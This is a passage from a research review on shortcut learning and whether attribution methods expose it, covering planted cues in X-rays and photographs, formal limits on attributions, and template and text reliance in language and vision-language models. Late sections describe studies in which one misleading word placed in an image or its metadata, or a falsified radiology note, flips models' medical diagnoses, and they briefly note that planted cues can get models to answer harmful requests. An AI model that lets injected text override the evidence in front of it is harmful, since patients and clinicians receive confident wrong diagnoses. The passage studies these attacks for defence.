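A person who checked 100 accepted rewrites found that 94 kept the correct answer. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o changed "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown", which avoids the listed words but still expresses negation. The test may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on negation in general. The rewrites also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change could overstate the effect of any one of them.

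On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Removing references to race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 46 percentage points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but that pattern is not spurious, because an insult is a reasonable sign of toxicity.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to divide the training data into groups and correct the models. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups. No correction method was best on both tasks. Finding the patterns and writing the paired texts for MNLI cost less than $10 in language-model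 fees.

### When a search finds nothing

As in Organisation E's test, a failure found through an attribution is real even if the attribution was inaccurate. If the search finds no failures, the model may be sound or the search may have missed its weaknesses.

For example, the last pattern in the MNLI table lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as negation did. It failed the test partly because 27 pairs of texts were too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignored the pattern.

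*UNMASK* also found no shortcuts in BERT when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, since the patterns they tested were words such as "stupid" and "excellent", which express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. But their ten patterns didn't include numerical ratings, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found to change BERT's answers on reviews from the same collection. The method also finds only cues that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style.

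A search guided by attributions can miss failures if it ranks words incorrectly. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) warns that two common ways of ranking words for an attack, deleting each word and using simple gradients, can misrepresent what the model relies on. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a defence that detects adversarial text by testing how sensitive a model is to changes in the most influential words, and reports that the defence's success also depends heavily on how it ranks those words.

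Random testing at least lets a developer put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share $p$ of texts, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random texts is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 100,000 random texts without a failure, a developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 100,000, which would still allow up to 300 failures in ten million texts.

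A guided search gives no such limit, because its texts aren't a random sample of those the model will receive. In the injury project, the time one group of contractors needed to fool the classifier with one tool rose from 13 to 26 minutes after adversarial training. That increase can't be converted into a failure rate. The team's estimates from random stories were 3.0 failures per 100,000 accepted continuations before the training and 2.2 after it, but they were too uncertain to show any improvement.

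## Controlled tests of whether attributions reveal an unknown shortcut

Heat maps can expose a shortcut in a real model, as they did with the photographer's tag, but nobody can tell how many other shortcuts they failed to show. Researchers avoid this problem in controlled tests by planting a cue in the training images, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the attributions reveal it.

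In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations can help people diagnose faulty models. In one experiment, a model learned to tell dogs from birds in photographs whose backgrounds always matched the animal, and many explanation methods correctly highlighted the background. But the researchers had planted the background themselves, so they knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

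### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a cue to images of only one class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the cue to images of children who had not reached puberty.

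To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the cue, and measured how often the model switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{linked class with the cue} \mid \text{another class without it}).$$

In this paired test, the score is 0.9 if 90 out of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

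They then compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The comparisons were:

- Known signal: the faulty model's map of a tagged image against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag.
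- Cause for concern: the faulty model's map of an untagged image against the normal model's map of the same image. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert a developer who had only untagged images.
- False alarm: the normal model's map of a tagged image against the faulty model's map. A high value means that a sound model looks faulty. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

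The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map | Known signal, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
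| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods found the tag when the image contained it, but none found the blur. The methods also partly highlighted the tag for the normal model, which did not use it. In the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the faulty model's did (0.71).

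Guided backpropagation scored best at finding the tag and worst on false alarms. One likely reason is that its maps depend too little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which maps from methods of this type did not change when a network's later layers were changed.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods gave no warning of an unknown tag, but the first three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which on their own scale means that the two models' maps were only weakly similar. This difference may not help a developer, who usually has no normal model to compare with and wouldn't know what it meant. Two normal models trained separately might also produce different maps.

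This measure also assumes that the developer sees only untagged images. A held-out test set from the same source would normally include tagged ones, and someone who looked at enough maps could notice a highlighted tag without having suspected it. Sorting heat maps into groups exposed the padded strips beside the aeroplanes in this way. In that case false alarms are the bigger obstacle, because a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model used it.

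### Concept scores and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score individual pixels. One was testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". The user collects images that show the concept. A linear classifier then learns to separate these from other images using the network's internal activity $h$, and its weights $v$ give the direction in which the activity shifts when the concept is present. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

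$$\nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v.$$

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, with $v$ equal to (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the "pre-puberty" score equal to (2, 1). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so shifting the activity towards "tag" raises the "pre-puberty" score. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class with positive sensitivity.

TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable for the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The researchers also calculated scores for parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, but these did not differ detectably between the normal and faulty models. A developer who tested only medical concepts would therefore have found nothing wrong. A related method chooses the concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated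 the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. For a tagged test image, a faulty model's most influential training images tended to be tagged as well. But to find the shortcut, a developer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the results had in common. A common quality check could even be misleading, because it measures how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose when the model was faulty.

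### What people decided with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

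| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw heat maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, with or without the warning. Those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. Only the group that had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

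Even without a warning, each explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants had become unsure rather than found the fault. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests that this explanation only made them more doubtful in general.

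The result for TCAV is also ambiguous. Its users rated the faulty model one point below the normal one with or without a warning, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. Warned users may have rejected the faulty model because they were better at detecting the fault or because they were more suspicious of any model, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that developers use attributions to confirm a suspected shortcut. They advise computing the attributions for images that contain the cue, and for the class that developers think the cue favours.

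### Heat maps that highlight whatever stands out

A more recent experiment looked more closely at false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. They made three versions of the data with a translucent watermark:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful cue.
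- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was useless.
- In the plain version, no photograph had it.

The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on photographs similar to their training data but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

Clark and colleagues then made heat maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They used five methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark. Adding the watermark raised it to about 2 for all the networks, including those trained without watermarks.

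Across all the maps, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared only the confounded and balanced networks, the difference in training explained 2% to 3%. A developer who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps could hardly tell whether the network depended on it. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

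Part of the cause is that several methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so a bright pixel stored as 1 can get a larger attribution than a dark one stored as 0. Clark and colleagues trained new networks with the coding reversed, so that dark pixels had the high values. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less weight when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks.

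A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For networks that had learned to use lightness, AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more weight in brighter pictures than in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

One objection is that a watermark unrelated to the answer can still influence a network. If one pixel records the animal's brightness plus the watermark's, and another records only the watermark's, a good model would subtract the second from the first. The second pixel would then deserve an attribution, although it doesn't indicate whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Unfamiliar watermarks can also disturb a network. The AUC of networks trained on plain photographs fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded ones. Clark and colleagues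 expect attributions to identify features that predict the answer, which is a stricter standard than influence on the output. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs that stricter standard, because a network that subtracts a watermark is working properly.

Clark and colleagues also question the best-known success of heat maps, the discovery of the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, because a tag would probably look bright on any model's map. Their objection is fair if the map is the only evidence, but the researchers who found the shortcut also confirmed it by adding the tag to photographs and removing it.

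### Cues that matter when they are missing

A model trained on images with a planted cue doesn't necessarily rely on that cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the dog and bird photographs from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. The model could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone or both. An attribution map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct, although the original test would have counted it as a failure.

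Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to photographs of similar-looking bird species. They then altered only the images labelled positive, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Because the original pictures didn't predict the labels, any model with an accuracy far above 50% had to be using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 scored above 95%.

For these models, almost all the attribution should fall inside the region $F$ where the alteration could appear. Zhou and colleagues measured its share,

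$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. They tested five methods, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random noise would have scored 40%.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The absence of a watermark perfectly predicted the negative class, so the empty corner should have received the attribution. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none. Methods that alter the image have a further difficulty because they can easily cover a watermark but are unlikely to create one. The same problem could affect a skin-cancer classifier that labels a mole benign because there is no ink beside it. The heat map would have nothing obvious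 to highlight, and the doctor might assume that the classifier had based its prediction on the mole.

None of the methods was reliable for hard-to-see cues either, and these are the cues developers need the most help with. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, even though all the models depended on the watermark. For most other combinations of method and alteration, a cue's visibility had no consistent effect on attribution.

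Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, the model must have used the articles to score over 97%. The researchers then examined its attention weights, internal numbers that control how much each word contributes and that some people read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights gave almost no sign that the model relied on articles.

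The study's main advice is for developers to test their chosen method before examining the real model. They should train other models that are certain to use a known cue, then check that the method finds it. This would reveal an unsuitable method with little effort, although a method that finds a watermark could still miss a blur.

### Evidence in favour of attributions

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They tested the similarity measures on simple drawings of hearts and ovals, using two artificial kinds of heat map. The ideal kind highlighted a planted stripe when a model relied on it, and the other was pure noise. Both measures scored the worthless noise almost the same as the ideal maps. The known-signal measure gave the ideal maps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, while the cause-for-concern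 measure gave them 0.991 and 0.996 respectively.

The criticism applies less directly to the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random natural photographs have a similarity below 0.005, so a good map is easier to tell from noise on their scale. But the criticism does show that a similarity of 0.4 or 0.9 has no fixed meaning across different kinds of image.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to identify which kind had produced an explanation, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier had found nothing useful in the explanations.

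Heat maps from integrated gradients did much better. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time for all three cues (a square, a stripe and random noise). On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time. It could even identify faulty networks from maps of images that had no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although a person would see no obvious sign in those maps. Its accuracy on these was at least 98% for the three-dimensional shapes and 59% to 69% for the flat ones.

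So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see in them. This fits the results of Clark and colleagues, who found that reliance on the watermark had a very small but statistically significant effect on the maps. But the classifier needed examples from 140 networks, labelled by whether each network relied on that particular cue. A developer who could produce those labels would already know the cue, so Cardozo and colleagues don't show how to find an unknown shortcut.

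Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark edge in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They then selected images for which adding the cue changed the network's answer, and asked two questions:

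- What share of the cue's pixels are among the 10% with the highest attributions?
- How much does the map change when the cue is added?

SHAP gave the best results of the five methods applied to an ordinary network. It detected the tag extremely well but had difficulty with the thin lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a patch can cover a small tag completely. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the network relied on it, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

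Attri-Net, a network designed to be easier to interpret, had the best overall balance. It first produces a map for each disease, then applies a simple formula to those maps to make its diagnosis. Developers would have to adopt this design from the start, because they can't use it to explain an already trained network.

These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues examined only images that contained a planted cue, and their pixel count didn't penalise highlights elsewhere in the image. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a person would notice the cue in the maps, and they describe trials with people as the ultimate test. Their findings support choosing SHAP over gradient maps when a small, visible object is a possible shortcut.

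### A mathematical limit

Better heat maps may not be enough to fix weak experimental results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the difficulty is built into popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

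With a single feature, completeness already determines the answer. The attribution has to be

$$f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three possible models:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| $5x - 4x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| $4x - 4x^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The first two models get the same attribution, but increasing the feature slightly raises the first score and sharply lowers the second. The third gets an attribution of zero, although its score is the most sensitive to the feature. If the feature were the darkness of a hospital tag, a developer could wrongly conclude that the third model ignored it, even though a slight change in the tag would alter the score. Two models can also behave identically near the input but get different attributions because they differ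 at the baseline.

The general theorem extends this to many features under two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the developer is asking about.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include one with any chosen behaviour inside that range and a simple shape, made of straight pieces, outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

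Suppose a developer uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of flagging any model that does respond, and specificity the lowest probability of clearing any model that doesn't. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing does equally well. Flipping a coin gives 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and flagging every model gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

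This theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy, don't guarantee a correct answer about how the model behaves near an input. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of a different claim, that no method can meet a few reasonable requirements.

The guarantee fails because it has to cover every model in a very large set. Attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked whether the attributions identified the features the score was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

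The image test treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it by up to 10% of its range. Removing a hospital tag changes many pixels at once, so these results don't directly measure how well a map reveals a tag. They are more relevant to someone who wants to know what a small change to one feature would do, such as a loan applicant wondering whether a slightly higher income would help.

The theorem leaves several options open. All the usual methods describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. A developer can also run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the score can't change faster than a rate $L$, any change of size $\varepsilon$ must affect a stretch of nearby values too, so random trials are likely to find it. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test with perfect specificity and, after $n$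 runs across a range of width $\delta$, a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark.

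This procedure is an extended paired test, so the developer still has to choose the feature first.

### Whether the attributions are stable

A developer who finds a suspicious feature also needs to know whether another method, a retrained model or a slightly different input would give the same result. The result depends heavily on the method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order.

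Retraining can change the order too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Much of the proof has been checked by computer. Suppose an X-ray dataset records both the hospital and the scanner, and each hospital has its own scanner. One model may use the hospital and another the scanner, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. If the stable ranking is also complete, it has to put one feature ahead of the other, so it will be wrong about one of the models.

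Shortcuts often create this situation, because a spurious cue and a genuine symptom both follow the diagnosis and are therefore correlated with each other. If doctors put ink mainly beside ragged moles, one training run might produce a model that relies mostly on ink and the next a model that relies more on the outline. A developer who checked the first model and then released a retrained version would have to check again. The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For boosted decision trees, which add many small trees one after another, the paper gives the ratio between the attributions of two features with correlation $\rho$ as

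$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would get about five times the attribution of its near-duplicate. The paper adjusts the formula behind this estimate to fit its experiments. In random forests, which average many independent trees, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

Small changes to an input can also alter its heat map. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the model may be at fault, though researchers often blame the attribution method. In one example, they added faint random noise to an image. The model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when each pixel shifted by at most 0.05, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06. An accurate heat map should change when the model's answer does, so it would be a mistake to penalise the method for that.

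Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare attributions only between inputs that the model itself treats as similar. The altered image $\tilde{x}$ has to stay close to the original, keep the same answer and get nearly the same score. Their measure is the average change in the attributions $g$ over such images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\bigl[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2\bigr].$$

A small value means that the method is stable, but a stable method can still be wrong. For example, a program that drew the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Explanations can also be manipulated, so a reassuring heat map is weak evidence when it comes from someone who wants the model approved.

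## Language and vision-language models that answer from the wrong cue

A text classifier chooses between a few labels, and a developer can list the patterns in its training data. General-purpose language models learn from trillions of words and answer almost any question in free text, but they can still learn shortcuts, for example from the grammar of a question.

### Sentence patterns linked to a subject

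In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a model's training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions of this form are about geography, a model could learn to link the form with geography and give too little weight to the words. One model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

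The researchers tested this by further training OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation, such as place and country, had its own template. They then reworded the statements and also moved pairs into templates from other subject areas. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

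| Wording | Illustration | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when questions used another area's template in its original wording. With the familiar template, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the model relied little on the meaning of those words. But it seldom gave the expected answer to nonsense, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is unusual.

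The real training statements were vaguer than these illustrations and said only that two things were associated. This kept the wording from revealing the subject, but it also made the template the main clue to what kind of answer was expected, so training encouraged the model to learn the template. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

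Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models. For each example, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words with synonyms. On a task about the mood of tweets, accuracy was lower with unfamiliar templates for three of the four models:

- OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters): 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones
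- GPT-4o: 69% and 36%
- GPT-4o-mini: 100% and 44%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 33% and 33%

This way of sorting the templates creates part of the gap. A template that fails in its original wording will probably fail again with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. GPT-4o-mini's accuracies with familiar templates are also all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they come from very few prompts. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the data in question.

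The same kind of link can also lead a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar effect from planted links between a question's style and its answer. The stronger the link, the less accurately models answered questions about people they had learned about. No one appears to have published a repeat of the template tests on models from late 2026, and Shaib and colleagues didn't test models that reason step by step before answering.

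### Medical images and the text beside them

Vision-language models accept images and text together, so a model can use the text as a cue when answering a question about the image. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the text affects these answers. An expanded version, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covered eight models and 1,090 cases and again found that predictions about images depended largely on the text. The figures below come from an earlier version with 1,014 cases and older models.

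Most of the cases came from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a quiz in which readers see a medical image and choose one of five answers. Some questions ask only for the diagnosis, while others describe the patient at length. On 945 of these cases, GPT-4V Turbo, a model from 2023, was right 37% of the time with the image alone, 48% with the text alone and 63% with both. Human readers averaged 49%.

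The model did better when questions contained more text, whereas people did not. When the text was very informative, adding the image did not change the model's accuracy. A later comparison, *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, found no significant drop in accuracy for Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro when the image was missing from 200 such cases.

It is reasonable for a model to use the text, since a patient's history is evidence that doctors use too, but wrong text can mislead it. Buckley and colleagues added misleading text to the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. When an imaginary colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's answer in 68% of cases. When an invented patient history pointed to another disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

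Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected cases the model got right, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. If the model either recognised an image or guessed at random among the five options, about 43% of the 348 answers were guesses. Asking again without misleading text would then give about 66% accuracy, far above 27% or 6.8%.

### One misleading word

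*AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026), a study in the journal *Cancers*, shows how little text is needed to mislead a model. In April 2026, the researchers tested three models on 52 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half harmless moles and half invasive melanomas. They then added one word that contradicted the laboratory diagnosis, "malign" for a mole and "benign" for a melanoma. The word appeared in small letters in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (information stored with the image), or in both. Each model evaluated every version three times.

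| Model | Sensitivity, no word | Specificity, no word | Accuracy, no word | Accuracy, word in corner | Accuracy, word in metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 76.9% | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Every answer was wrong when the word appeared in both places. If the word had only made the models guess, they would have scored about 50%, so accuracy near zero means that they almost always repeated the word.

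Nothing else in the answers would have warned a user. The models' stated confidence was, on average, no lower with the word than without it, and their estimates of details such as the patient's age hardly changed. The models contradicted themselves across the three attempts for 15% to 25% of lesions when the word was absent, but gave the same wrong answer every time in at least 98% of cases when it was present. A developer who treated consistency as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the manipulated answers most.

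Unlike surgical ink and camera stickers, which change how a picture looks, this word states a diagnosis, so a model could reasonably take it for a doctor's label, especially when its own reading of the picture is only slightly better than guessing. The prompt didn't warn that labels might be wrong, and the study had no comparison with a correct or irrelevant word. The researchers chose every word knowing the true diagnosis, which an attacker often wouldn't know. They describe the result as an upper limit, and they couldn't determine how the metadata reached the models.

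Together, the two studies suggest that a tendency that usually improves a model's answers also lets outsiders control them. They don't establish this, because they tested different models on different tasks, and the *Cancers* study didn't measure whether accurate text helped its models.

### Correct and misleading notes for the same X-ray

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) measured both effects in the same ten models. They showed each model 240 chest X-rays and asked it to choose one of 12 labels for each. Each X-ray appeared once alone, once with a preliminary note based on its real report, and once with a version of that note that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different finding. The table gives the accuracy of the three commercial models.

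| Model | X-ray alone | Correct note | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% |

Lee and colleagues measured the harm using only X-rays that a model had labelled correctly without a note. The misleading note changed 78% of these answers to wrong ones, averaged over all ten models, compared with 13% for the correct note. About 85% of the new errors matched the finding the note suggested.

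They also tried misleading visual cues, such as an arrow pointing at the wrong place. The arrow made 62% of the correct answers wrong, but only about 17% of those errors matched the intended finding. This may be partly because an arrow doesn't name a disease.

This is better evidence that reliance on text creates a vulnerability, because the image stays the same and only the accuracy of the note changes. However, the models read the X-rays poorly to begin with, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. They also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't point out a contradiction. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 changed fewer answers when the prompt warned it of possible conflicts.

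### Results from late 2026

Tests from November 2026 used newer models, but none of them repeated the misleading-word experiment. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, kept the question fixed and removed the evidence from the image. They used software to replace a polyp, tumour or other lesion with artificial tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Their main measure is

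$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}),$$

where "denied" means that the model said the finding was absent or passed the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that reacts only to signs of editing. A model that depends entirely on the lesion scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.31, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.34 and Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine commercial models tested, scored 0.47.

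*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models with a misleading image. It paired real chest X-rays with generated photographs of a patient's skin, hands or face. In mismatched pairs, the X-ray suggested a disease but the photograph didn't show its outward signs. For example, one X-ray fitted chickenpox pneumonia, but the photograph showed ordinary acne. The last two columns of the table give the share of these 40 photographs in which the model described a significant abnormality that wasn't there.

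| Model | Erased lesions still reported | False findings, photograph alone | False findings, with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The models often misread the photograph in ways that fitted the X-ray, such as describing acne as chickenpox blisters. The increase in false findings was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon. When the X-ray and photograph belonged together, the extra image reduced errors, as accurate text had. Another language model marked the answers, which adds some uncertainty. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real patient's case, where a system accepted a history that conflicted with the scan and interpreted the scan to match.

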